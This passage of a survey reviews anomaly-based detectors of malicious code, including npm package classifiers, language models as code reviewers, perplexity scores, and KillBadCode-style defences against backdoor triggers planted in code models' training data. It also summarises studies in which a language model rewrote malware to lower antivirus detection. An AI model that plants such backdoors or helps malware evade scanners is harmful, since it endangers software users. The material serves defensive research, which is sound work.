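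Amalfi used a one-class support vector machine (SVM) and two supervised classifiers. The supervised ones were a decision tree, which sorts packages through a series of questions about their features, and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence.

Sejfia and Schäfer trained on npm's archive of 643 malicious package versions and 1,147 harmless versions of the same packages. Only 63 of the malicious versions came from otherwise harmless packages, so the harmless examples probably came from a small number of projects. That is a narrow reference distribution for a registry that then had over 1.7 million packages.

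The classifiers used eleven features. Eight cover what a package's code can do: handle personal information such as passwords, use files, start other programs, use the network, encrypt data, encode data, generate code as it runs, and run scripts during installation. Another uses entropy to detect compressed code or binary files. The last two are the time since the previous version and the type of update, such as a major release or a small fix.

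Amalfi measured the first nine as changes from the previous version. The neglected web framework jasmin shows why. Its version 0.0.3, which an attacker had presumably published, began to read password fields, encode data and access cookies. Many harmless packages do all three, but jasmin had never done any of them.

Each day, Sejfia and Schäfer inspected the packages the classifiers had flagged, spending at most five minutes on each. They then retrained the classifiers on that day's packages, treating every unflagged package as harmless. The totals below are sums of their daily counts.

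| Classifier | Malicious versions found, whole week | False alarms, whole week | Malicious versions found, last six days | False alarms, last six days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78 | 1,017 | 44 | 85 |
| One-class SVM | 39 | 194 | 19 | 92 |
| Naive Bayes | 20 | 1,493 | 7 | 40 |

The three classifiers found some of the same malicious versions, and together they found 90 of the 95. A search for exact copies of known malware found the other five. The table leaves out the effect of that search on each classifier's total. It also leaves out the effect of a tool that dismissed an alarm if it could rebuild the package from its public source code. That tool removed fewer than a tenth of the false alarms.

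The false alarm figures for the whole week are too high, because the classifiers flagged more packages on the first day than the researchers could check, and the researchers counted the unchecked ones as harmless. The last six days are a better guide. Over those days, the SVM had a false positive rate of about 0.13%, and 17% of its alarms were real, compared with 34% of the decision tree's alarms.

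The 17% figure overstates how well the SVM did on most days, because 18 of the 19 malicious versions it found came on a single day. The search for copies found nine more packages identical to ones the SVM caught that day, so many of the 18 may have come from the same campaign. On the other five days, the SVM found one malicious version and raised 88 false alarms, while the decision tree found 27 and raised 69.

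The SVM's alarms had been far more reliable in the laboratory. When Sejfia and Schäfer tested it on their training collection, holding back a tenth of the data at a time, 98% of its alarms were real. But 36% of that collection was malicious, and they had tuned one of the SVM's settings on the same data. The SVM detected only 27% of the malicious packages in this test. Its detection rate during the live week is unknown because nobody could inspect the tens of thousands of packages it didn't flag.

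Nearly all the packages that Amalfi caught sent personal information to a remote computer, but Amalfi rarely caught them with the feature meant to detect this. An installation script or the use of the network usually triggered the alarm instead. Amalfi might have missed a malicious package that ran its code less conspicuously.

The precision a detector needs to be useful depends on how much work or disruption each alarm causes. The SVM raised 111 alarms in the last six days, true and false. At five minutes each, one person could check them in about nine hours, which is a reasonable amount of work for finding 19 malicious packages. Blocking every flagged package automatically would be unreasonable, because five of every six would be harmless. Sejfia and Schäfer checked alarms for only a week, as part of a study. Someone who checked them every day might start to ignore them, as Axelsson predicted.

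The workload can be much worse. An earlier system by Garrett and colleagues, which used clustering to find unusual npm updates, flagged 539 out of 2,288, or nearly a quarter. According to Sejfia and Schäfer, its developers did not examine the results in detail, so nobody knows whether any of the updates were malicious.

Amalfi is now mostly a baseline for newer tools, some of which are supervised classifiers with richer features. *A Machine Learning-Based Approach For Detecting Malicious PyPI Packages* (Samaana, Costa and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on 5,193 popular Python packages and 138 malicious ones, using package details and the text of suspicious lines as well as what the code can do. Its reported F1 score was 0.94. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, which is 1 only if both are perfect.

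Other new tools rely on language models. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional program analysis to find sensitive operations, such as sending data or running system commands, and extract the code around them. A language model then judges whether the extracted code is malicious. In a test on 9,545 JavaScript packages, MalTotal detected 88.9% of the malicious ones with a precision of 93.3%, compared with 84.3% and 91.5% for Amalfi.

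These figures again come from a collection in which 36% of packages are malicious. They imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. If MalTotal had the same error rates on a typical week of npm uploads, only about 2% of its alarms would be for malicious packages.

### Language models as package reviewers

A language model can also classify a package directly, without an anomaly score or training on labelled packages. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, using five prompt styles and up to three temperature settings. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

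The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most errors were false alarms. The detection rate fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, but precision fell below 50% in 51% of them.

Results also depended heavily on the prompt and the temperature setting. Prompts without examples averaged an F1 of 0.74, while prompts with a few worked examples averaged 0.23. With one style of prompt, changing only the temperature raised the coding model Qwen-3 Coder's F1 from 0 to a perfect 1.

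Four models scored perfectly in at least one set-up, but the test was small. To save money, Ryan and colleagues used one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, and no harmless package had more than 260 lines of code. A model that raises no false alarms on 93 files could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. At npm's base rate, that would mean about 30 false alarms for every true alarm. The packages are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

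The base rate is uncertain. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI, the main Python package registry, has 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, if a detector had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, 55% of its alarms would be real, instead of 8%. But they compared the registry's total size with the number of malicious packages in a public archive, and the ratio among new uploads may be very different.

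In a larger test on all 370 malicious packages in their collection, Ryan and colleagues asked the models to identify the malicious behaviour. The average F1 was 0.69 for broad categories, such as data theft, and 0.48 for specific techniques. The models often reacted to common operations without identifying their purpose. They could mistake a script that downloaded a safe program for one that installs malware, or ordinary set-up code for an attack during installation. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in MalTotal, which sometimes flagged harmless tools used for system administration and automated testing.

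A language model can therefore raise false alarms for much the same reason as an anomaly detector, because harmless code sometimes does things that look suspicious. But it also gives reasons that an analyst can check, which narrows Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap, although the reasons may be wrong. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to select packages for human review, but not to explain what a malicious package does. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model in the study, dates from April 2025.

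Ryan and colleagues give no prices, but Zhao and colleagues report that reviewing 2,168 code repositories with the model DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $86.25, or about four cents each, without MalTotal's extraction step. Extraction cut the cost to $5.19. At these rates, a week of npm uploads would cost roughly $3,800 without extraction and $230 with it, if the packages were of similar size. In a pilot study, a quarter of the malicious repositories were also too long for the model to read whole.

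### Where an anomaly score helps

An anomaly score is a poor sole basis for judging code when attacks are rare, because it either misses most attacks or flags far more harmless files than malicious ones. It is more useful where a false alarm does little harm, such as in choosing which files to examine more closely (triage) or which examples to label.

Triage raises the base rate of malicious files for the next reviewer. In the example with 100,000 files, the detector passes on 1,089, of which 8% are malicious, compared with 0.1% of the full set. Suppose a language model reviews these files and also has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 81 malicious files and about 10 harmless ones, so 89% of the final alarms are real. The model reads only about 1% of the original files.

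That result optimistically assumes that the detector and the language model make unrelated mistakes. The language model may well also flag harmless files that the detector flagged as unusual. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, the final list has 81 malicious files and about 100 harmless ones, so only 45% of the alarms are real. The combined detection rate falls to 81% in both cases, and the language model never receives the 10 malicious files that the detector classified as normal.

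Samaana and colleagues cite a detector by Liang and colleagues that used anomaly detection to cut the review workload for packages by 97.51%. It had trouble with small pieces of malicious code, so reviewing fewer packages may mean missing some attacks.

The security company Sophos has tried using anomaly detection to choose examples to label. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron (2025) describe trying to improve a supervised classifier for command lines, the typed instructions that start and control programs. Attackers and administrators both use command lines constantly, and administrators' commands can be long and strange. Gelman and Bergeron say that anomaly detection alone often produces too many false alarms for this task. The classifier also raised false alarms, because its harmless training examples were mostly simple, common commands.

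They used anomaly detection to find the harmless commands that the training data lacked. Throughout January 2025, they ran three detectors on Sophos's records: an isolation forest, a clustering method that measures distance from the nearest group's centre, and principal component analysis. In one version of the experiment, they covered all of the roughly 50 million different commands Sophos recorded each day and described them with hand-designed features, such as entropy and signs of data transfer. In a cheaper version, they used a daily sample of 4 million and described the commands with embeddings.

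After removing near-duplicates, Gelman and Bergeron had OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, label each unusual command as harmless or malicious. They added the harmless ones to the classifier's training data. For this to work, the detectors only had to find varied commands, not attacks.

The language model also had an easier task than judging every command. Analysts checked a full week of its labels and found that nearly 100% of the commands it labeled harmless were harmless. That figure is easy to reach when almost all commands are harmless, for the same reason that a detector that never raises an alarm is nearly always right. An occasional missed attack among the new examples would probably do limited damage to the training data, but a live detector that missed the same attack could let an intruder in.

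Gelman and Bergeron tested the method with two existing sets of training data, one with labels from simple text-matching rules and one with labels that combined such rules with results from sandboxes, customer investigations and other customer data. They report the area under the curve, presumably the AUROC, on two tests. One, the incident test, used expert-labelled commands, some of which came from investigations of real incidents. The other used commands from the three weeks after the training period.

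| Training data | Incident test | Following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Combined sources, plus harmless anomalies from all commands | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| Combined sources, plus harmless anomalies from the sample | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| Rules only | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Rules only, plus harmless anomalies from all commands | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| Rules only, plus harmless anomalies from the sample | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

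Without the new examples, the classifier trained on combined sources was almost perfect on the later commands but not much better than chance on the incident test. The incident test matters more because Gelman and Bergeron say it closely resembles what their deployed classifiers encounter. Adding harmless anomalies from the full set of commands raised the incident test score by about 28 points for the classifier trained on combined sources and 6 points for the one trained on the rules. Anomalies from the smaller sample raised the combined-source classifier's score by 19 points and had almost no effect on the other.

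Gelman and Bergeron say that the new examples significantly reduced false positives, but they publish no false positive rates. A higher area under the curve is consistent with fewer false alarms and does not show how many remain at the threshold an operator would choose. Sophos evaluated its own method, and it sells security products. The most useful missing test would compare the new examples with an equal number of harmless commands chosen at random. Some of the gain may have come from having more training data rather than from the anomaly detectors' choice of commands, and without that test it is not possible to tell.

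## When a language model judges how normal code is

A language model can score how unusual code is without hand-chosen features. It reads code as tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words, and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. Code with many improbable tokens counts as unusual. This works as a detector only if harmful code is less probable than harmless code, which is doubtful when another language model wrote the harmful code.

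### Predictability as an anomaly score

The usual score is the average negative log-probability per token, which researchers call cross-entropy:

s(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and base-2 logarithms give a score in bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this score. Averaging stops long files from scoring high just because they are long.

Suppose a function that computes an average ends with `return total / count`. With invented probabilities, the four tokens score as follows:

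| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `total` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `/` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `count` | 1/2 | 1 |

The average is 5/4 = 1.25 bits, and the perplexity is about 2.4. If the programmer types `*` by mistake and the model gives it a probability of 1/64, that token adds 6 bits to the total. With the other probabilities unchanged, the average doubles to 2.5 bits and the perplexity rises to about 5.7.

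Code that multiplies for a good reason would get the same score. In a 1,000-token file, the mistake adds only 0.005 bits to the average, so detectors that look for small flaws score single lines or tokens instead.

The idea goes back to Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), who argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* that the code programmers write is even more repetitive than English prose. They used n-gram models, which predict each token by counting what followed the same n − 1 tokens in the training data. They concluded that "even a fairly simple statistical model can capture a surprising amount of regularity" (quoted in Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*).

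In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) found that lines with bugs tended to be less predictable than other lines, and became more predictable once programmers fixed them. According to *ANVIL*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Ray and colleagues' 10-gram model, trained on 35 million lines, found bugs about as accurately as static analysers, which check code for errors without running it.

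### Rebuilding masked lines

Wang and colleagues' system, ANVIL, replaces the 10-gram model with a large language model. It looks for insecure code rather than malicious code, on the assumption that security flaws are rare in the model's training data, so the model gives them low probability.

The system removes one line at a time and has the model fill the gap from the code before and after it. The context is normally the whole function, up to 500 lines. ANVIL then compares the model's line with the original and adds up four measurements, each adjusted to a common scale:

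- the cross-entropy of the original line
- whether the model's line matches the original exactly
- how confident the model was about the first token
- how complex the original line is, measured by the number of elements in its syntax

The exact match is included because a tiny difference can matter a lot. If the original is `if (a >= 0)` and the model writes `if (a > 0)`, the average cross-entropy may be low, but the extra `=` could let a program read past the end of an array. The confidence measurement reflects a pattern in the data, where the model was moderately confident on most insecure lines and more often very confident or very unsure on the others.

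Wang and colleagues say the method uses no labelled training data. That is true of the language model, but they set the scales for the four measurements using Magma, a collection of known flaws in nine C and C++ projects. They then tested ANVIL on Magma itself and two other collections, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's CodeLlama.

| Test data | Insecure lines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
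| Magma, with an equal number of other lines | 256 | 0.663 |
| PrimeVul, about 360,000 lines in all | 924 | 0.618 |
| Flaws published after the model's training data ends | 235 | 0.686 |

The last result suggests that ANVIL does not depend on the model having memorised the corrected code. On PrimeVul, three supervised detectors trained on other projects did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.518.

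ANVIL's scores are still low. With a fixed amount of context, cross-entropy alone reached at most 0.604 on Magma, and all four measurements together reached 0.615. Line complexity, which needs no language model, reached 0.556. Better models may not help much, since eleven models ranging from 0.5 billion to 33 billion parameters all scored between 0.605 and 0.663 on Magma, and the newest family did no better than CodeLlama.

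Insecure lines are also rare. At the threshold with the best F1 on PrimeVul, ANVIL caught 15.6% of the insecure lines with a precision of 0.62%. An analyst would have to read about 160 flagged lines to find one insecure line, compared with about 390 lines chosen at random. (The paper's appendix attributes these figures to a smaller set of about 35,000 lines, but a random choice there would have a precision of 2.7%, so they fit only the full set.)

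Wang and colleagues accept that false alarms may make ANVIL impractical on its own, and suggest using it to guide fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails. A false alarm then only wastes some computing time. They kept only the starting inputs that reached at least one of the 10% most anomalous lines, which removed 34% of them. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzers triggered an average of 39.6 bugs with the reduced set and 36.2 with the full one. The method also helped find two previously unknown flaws in SFML, a widely used multimedia library. But Wang and colleagues didn't test removing a third of the inputs at random, which might have helped too.

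The case for using this score is weaker for malicious code than for security flaws. A security flaw is usually a mistake, and there is some reason to expect a model to assign mistakes a low probability. Someone who writes malicious code does so deliberately, and every line can be ordinary. A model asked to fill in the line that copies Ana's documents to a backup drive might well write the same line whether Ana or an attacker controls the drive.

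### Finding poisoned training data

Code models learn from public code, and attackers can plant samples in it. In a code poisoning attack, each planted sample pairs a trigger, such as a rare token or a statement that never runs, with the behaviour the attacker wants. A model trained on enough of these samples acquires a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues noticed that triggers make code less predictable, and built a detector called KillBadCode on this observation. It first trains a 4-gram model on a small set of clean code. It then goes through the suspect data, deletes one token at a time and measures how far the cross-entropy of the snippet falls. For each token t, it adds up these falls over all the snippets that contain t:

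Δ(t) = Σ max(0, H(snippet) − H(snippet without t))

where H is the cross-entropy under the 4-gram model. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as likely triggers and discards every sample that contains one of them.

The method works because it sums each token's effect on predictability across all snippets. In one snippet that Sun and colleagues examined, deleting the harmless token `hex` made the code more predictable than deleting the trigger did. Over the full dataset, the trigger's total was far higher, because the attacker had to repeat it in many samples. ONION, an earlier method designed for prose, judges each text separately. On code, its average false positive rate was between 63% and 80%, depending on the task.

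*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of KillBadCode on four tasks, including finding defects and repairing code, with five kinds of attack on each. The attacks poisoned 1% of the training samples. KillBadCode detected every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of task and attack. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.4% and averaged about 6.8%, although the abstract gives 8.3%.

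For one attack on defect detection, the paper reports a false positive rate of 3.81% and a precision of 96.42%. The precision is misleading because it holds only if half the samples are poisoned. If 1% were poisoned, only about 21% of the discarded samples would be poisoned ones. This matters less than it would for a security team, because a false alarm only removes a clean sample from the training data. On defect detection, removing the flagged samples cut the attacks' average success rate from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% for a model trained on clean data. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

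Yuan and colleagues also tried larger models in place of the 4-gram model, on one of the poisoned datasets:

| Model that scores the code | Detection rate | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

They attribute the gap to context. The 4-gram model uses only the previous three tokens, so a token it has never seen causes a large jump in cross-entropy. CodeBERT and CodeLlama use the whole snippet, so one strange token barely changes their predictions. Training data may also contribute, since the 4-gram model was trained on a small set of clean code and the other two on vast public collections. A model that is better at predicting code can therefore be worse at detecting anomalies in it.

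The extended version, DetBadCode, adds two checks to reduce false alarms. The first rules out a suspected token unless it occurs disproportionately with one label, which a trigger must do for the model to learn from it. The second keeps a sample if deleting the suspected token would break the code or change its meaning. On defect detection, these checks cut the false positive rate from 14.88% to 2.04% for triggers made of randomly generated dead code, and from 23.43% to 14.41% for triggers hidden in variable names. The detection rate stayed at 100%.

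KillBadCode and DetBadCode benefit from repetition, because an attacker who poisons training data has to plant the same pattern many times. A detector of malicious programs usually lacks this advantage, because a single malicious package can do damage.

### Code that is too predictable

A language model generates text from tokens that it assigns a fairly high probability. Its output therefore tends to have low perplexity when scored by the same model, and often when scored by a different model trained on similar data. If an attacker uses a language model to write malicious code, that code may score as more normal than harmless code written by a person.

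In an invented example, harmless human-written programs average 2.5 bits per token with a standard deviation of 0.8, and machine-written malicious programs average 1.5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.14, far worse than chance. A threshold that flags 10% of the harmless programs would catch fewer than one in 10,000 of the malicious ones.

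DetBadCode offers some evidence that machine-written insertions are harder to detect. Yuan and colleagues tested it on triggers that a language model had written to suit the surrounding code. The detection rate fell to 94.22%, which is still high, but the false positive rate rose to 23.52%. These triggers were fragments inside mostly human-written code, so the result is only weak evidence about whole programs.

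Researchers found a similar problem in image models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2019). The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, partly because the house-number pictures had similar average pixel values but varied less. Short, repetitive code could receive a high likelihood for a comparable reason.

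A sample can have a high likelihood and still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But this happens only about three times in 100,000 attempts, so seeing it would be a reason to suspect a different coin. Typical results have about ten tails and an average surprisal of 0.47 bits per toss, compared with 0.15 bits for 100 heads.

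In a second paper from 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test based on this idea. It flags data whose score is too far from the usual value in either direction:

|s(x) − H| > ε

Here H is the average score of the reference data and ε is the tolerance. The original test averages the scores of a batch of samples, which makes it more sensitive but requires samples from the same source.

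In the invented example, a typicality test applied to single programs accepts scores between about 1.2 and 3.8 bits and flags 10% of harmless human-written programs. It catches 26% of the machine-written malicious programs, nearly all of them because they are too predictable. But if harmless machine-written programs have the same distribution of scores, the test flags 26% of those too, so it is detecting machine authorship rather than malice.

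### Detecting machine-written code

A defender could try to separate the two by first working out whether a model wrote the code and comparing it with harmless code of the same origin. That requires a reliable detector of machine-written code.

SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public competition, tested how well such detectors cope with unfamiliar code. One of its questions, according to ACL's description, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, is whether a system trained on competitive programming can recognise machine-written code in GitHub repositories. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the training data for the main task consisted of 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems, about 457,000 in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test added five languages, and research and production code.

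Detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar code did much worse on the test. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.9935 on the training data and 0.3532 on unfamiliar languages and domains. The detector still caught 88% of the machine-written code, but people had written 78% of the code it labelled machine-written. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a system trained to rely less on surface details such as names. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, fell only from 0.993 to 0.845.

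The threshold can be as much of a problem as the model. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3. It scored 0.480 with the usual threshold of 50% confidence, slightly below the 0.5 for random guessing. When they labelled code as machine-written only at 100% confidence, the same model scored 0.698 and came tenth of 81 entries in the unofficial ranking. A defender who meets unfamiliar code has no test labels for checking whether the threshold is wrong.

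The main task did not isolate the effect of unfamiliar generators. A second task included new models, but only from families in the training data. Entrants had to identify whether a person or one of ten model families wrote each sample. Skurla and colleagues' detector had a macro F1 of 0.396, compared with 0.091 for guessing. Chauhan and Nur found that standard training on this task gave an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of only 0.086. A detector would get roughly the same scores by calling everything human-written, since people wrote 88.4% of the samples.

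A third task covered edited code, with four classes: human-written, machine-written, a mixture of the two, and machine-written code made to look human. Skurla and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 0.686. In a separate analysis on related data, their detector was worst at recognising mixed code and most often confused it with purely machine-written code. Mixed code is common because programmers routinely edit what a model gives them and ask models to complete their own work.

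The failures of these supervised classifiers make the two-step plan risky, although they do not measure perplexity directly. If the first step assigns a program to the wrong author, the second step compares it with the wrong reference.

### Treating machine text as normal

Another approach treats machine-written text as normal and human writing as the anomaly. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this on prose in *Human Texts Are Outliers*. They argue that texts from language models resemble one another, while human writing varies too much for any sample to represent it. They prove that when human writing is much more varied than the training sample, there is a classifier that is nearly optimal on the training data but much worse in the real world. They do not prove that ordinary training produces such a classifier.

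The main detector uses Deep SVDD with machine-written texts as the normal class, so it classifies texts far from the centre as human-written. On DeepFake, a collection of texts by people and 27 language models, the detector had an AUROC of 0.983. With the threshold set to catch 95% of one class, it misjudged 8.9% of the other. An ordinary two-class version of the same system had an AUROC of 0.890 and misjudged 75.8%.

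The detector also performed well on unfamiliar material. Its AUROC was 0.979 on subjects absent from the training data and 0.934 on texts from unfamiliar models, although the error rate at the 95% setting rose to 25.8% for those models. On RAID, a collection that includes paraphrased and otherwise altered machine text, the AUROC was 0.947.

A second part of the training uses human texts to push the two classes apart, so the method is not a pure one-class detector. Some of the evidence that machine texts lie closer together comes from a network trained this way. The method's advantage over rival detectors is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for some of them. For example, it reports an AUROC for Binoculars on DeepFake of 0.617 in a table and 0.881 in the text.

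Zeng and colleagues did not test whether code behaves like prose in this respect. If it does, their result is a problem for detectors that learn from harmless human-written code. The detectors' reference distribution would have to be broad enough to cover everything people write, and machine-written malicious code could easily fit inside it. Using machine-written code as the reference instead does not solve this, because a password stealer and a temperature converter from the same model would both count as normal, and the *Quake* line would be an anomaly.

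### When the reference goes out of date

Knowing that a model wrote a program is also less informative when models write most programs. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and an AI developer is not a typical employer of programmers. But if Anthropic had built a reference distribution from its human-written code from 2024, that distribution would describe only a small part of the code the company produces now.

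The effect on a detector depends on the type of score. This example uses the invented distributions again and assumes that harmless machine-written programs have the same scores as the malicious ones and make up 80% of new harmless code. Both detectors below have thresholds that flag 10% of harmless human-written programs.

| Detector | False positive rate, human-written code only | False positive rate, 80% machine-written | Detection rate, machine-written malicious code |
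|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only surprising code | 10% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| Flags surprising and very predictable code | 10% | 23% | 26% |

The first detector has almost stopped flagging machine-written code of any kind. It raises only a fifth as many false alarms as before, nearly all of them on code written by people. The second detector raises more than twice as many false alarms as before. An operator who tracked only the false positive rate would keep the first detector, even though the second is the better choice.

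Rebuilding the reference from recent code, including machine-written code, would remove the false alarms caused by authorship alone. But the typicality test would then treat very predictable code as normal and miss most of the malicious programs it had caught. The operator might also have to rebuild the reference whenever programmers switch to a new model that writes code in a different style.

It is also harder to be sure that recent code is clean. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned just 0.5% of the supposedly clean code that KillBadCode learns from, its detection rate in one test fell from 100% to 0.11%. They suggest taking clean code from well-vetted public collections, or splitting it into parts, training a separate model on each and discarding any part whose model flags different code from the others. Well-vetted collections take time to assemble, so they will often contain older code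 than less carefully vetted sources.

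## What happened when detectors met machine-written malicious code

No published study appears to have trained a one-class detector on harmless code and tested it on malicious code from a language model. This is the main gap in the evidence, because only such a test would show directly whether anomaly-based detectors catch machine-written attacks. Wang and colleagues' detector looks for insecure code, and the one-class detectors in Amalfi and CBiGAN were tested on malware probably written mostly by people.

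The gap partly reflects researchers' habits. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, a paper on training detectors with very few malware samples, notes that malware detection typically relies on supervised models with large training sets. Rullo also finds that researchers who generate malware variants have mostly measured whether the variants evade existing detectors, and rarely whether they help build better ones.

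A good test would include harmless programs from the same language models that wrote the malicious ones. Without them, a detector could score well just by recognising machine-written code. The test would also need malicious programs that run, and a detection threshold set in advance using harmless code. Existing studies meet some of these conditions, but they test supervised classifiers and commercial products.

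### Training and testing on the same models

Kurt Pehlivanoğlu and Çoban (2025), in *Detection of Malicious Codes Generated by Large Language Models*, tested supervised classifiers on harmless and malicious code, all of it written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The classifiers used hand-picked features and embeddings from CodeBERT and CodeT5, two neural networks trained on code. The best F1 was 94.92%, on code from GPT-3.5. The classifiers did poorly on code from Claude.

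Using the same models to write the harmless code was sensible, because it stops a classifier from succeeding through authorship alone. But drawing the training and test sets from the same models still inflates the classifier's score, because a model tends to write similar programs in response to similar requests. Suppose a model writes ten nearly identical versions of each program, and researchers randomly assign 20% of all samples to the test set. If one version is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test program therefore has a correctly labelled near-copy in the training data, so the classifier can score well by memorizing that data.

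The subjects of the requests can also reveal which samples are malicious. If the malicious samples are keyloggers, which record what someone types, and the harmless ones sort lists, a classifier can learn to tell the two subjects apart. It may then flag a harmless program on a suspicious subject, such as a password manager.

Real attackers can pick another model or edit the code it writes. The poor results on Claude's code suggest that the choice of model matters, although the cause is unclear. Claude's malicious code may look more like its harmless code, or Claude may have weakened some of the harmful programs, so that some samples labeled malicious do little harm. Even the best result would not be good enough for a package registry. At npm's base rate, the classifier would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one, assuming the result came from a balanced test set with equal precision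 and detection rate.

### Old malware, rewritten

*LLMalMorph* is the most detailed test of commercial products. It used one open model with 22 billion parameters to rewrite functions in ten malware samples, each between 230 and 8,031 lines long, using six strategies. A person then fixed the compilation errors. The researchers submitted the resulting 618 variants to VirusTotal and Hybrid Analysis, two services that scan files with many antivirus engines.

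The paper's "detection rate" is the share of engines that flag a file, not the share of malicious files that one detector flags. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original. The table shows seven of the ten samples. Its last column shows how many of the variants with a lower rate still made nearly the same calls to Windows in the same order. The researchers took this similarity as a sign that the malware still worked.

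| Sample | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the variants, average | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |

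The average detection rate fell by 31 percentage points for Exeinfector, the smallest program, and by 10 to 15 points for the next four. It barely changed for the well-known ransomware Conti and Babuk. For every sample in the table, an average of at least 40% of engines still flagged the variants. The averages do not show which engines missed them, so someone who relies on a single engine cannot tell whether it would catch them.

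The 73% figure also includes many broken programs. By the researchers' measure, only about a fifth of the less-detected Conti variants still worked, and broken malware may well look less suspicious.

On Hybrid Analysis, the average share fell from 76% to 67% for Fungus, from 88% to 81% for Dexter, and from 50% to 37% for RansomWar. The results for five other samples are less reliable because the service sometimes skipped the antivirus scan and returned a much higher score from other methods.

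Rewriting sometimes made malware easier to detect. One strategy raised Exeinfector's detection rate on Hybrid Analysis from 27% to 41% after the model rewrote two of the malware's four functions. The researchers suspect that the model added a well-known anti-analysis function, which engines may recognise. A second strategy also raised the rate.

It is unclear how much the language model itself contributed to the reductions. The researchers ran MalGuise, an existing tool that alters compiled programs without a language model, on four of the samples. For three of them, the average share of VirusTotal engines that flagged the language model's variants was two to six percentage points lower than the share that flagged MalGuise's single variant. For the fourth, it was slightly higher. MalGuise was targeting a different detector, so the comparison does not show how well a tool designed to evade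 antivirus engines could do.

The researchers then tried three supervised classifiers, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two missed all ten samples before any rewriting. The third, MalGraph, flagged four of the originals, so the researchers measured evasion only on those. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91% against MalGraph. That figure comes from the Babuk sample and is the highest among 24 combinations of sample and strategy. In 15 of the 24, no variant evaded MalGraph. The paper does not report how many of the Babuk variants behind the 91% figure still worked.

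These results provide little evidence about anomaly-based detection. The researchers say VirusTotal's engines rely mainly on signatures and other static analysis, and a signature can fail when a file changes, whether or not the change makes the file look more ordinary. An anomaly-based detector that flags the original will miss the variant only if the changes make it look more ordinary. A model that learned from ordinary code might make such changes, but *LLMalMorph* did not measure how closely the variants resembled harmless software.

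### Synthetic malware that cannot run

In *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI*, Bao, Trousil and colleagues (2025) generated numerical descriptions of malware instead of programs. From about 40,000 malware files in 25 families, they kept only the opcodes, the names of the processor's instructions, such as `mov` and `call`. They converted each opcode into 104 numbers and averaged these over each file, then trained three generative models to produce new sets of 104 numbers: an ordinary GAN, a more stable version (WGAN-GP), and a diffusion model, which learns to recover data from noise.

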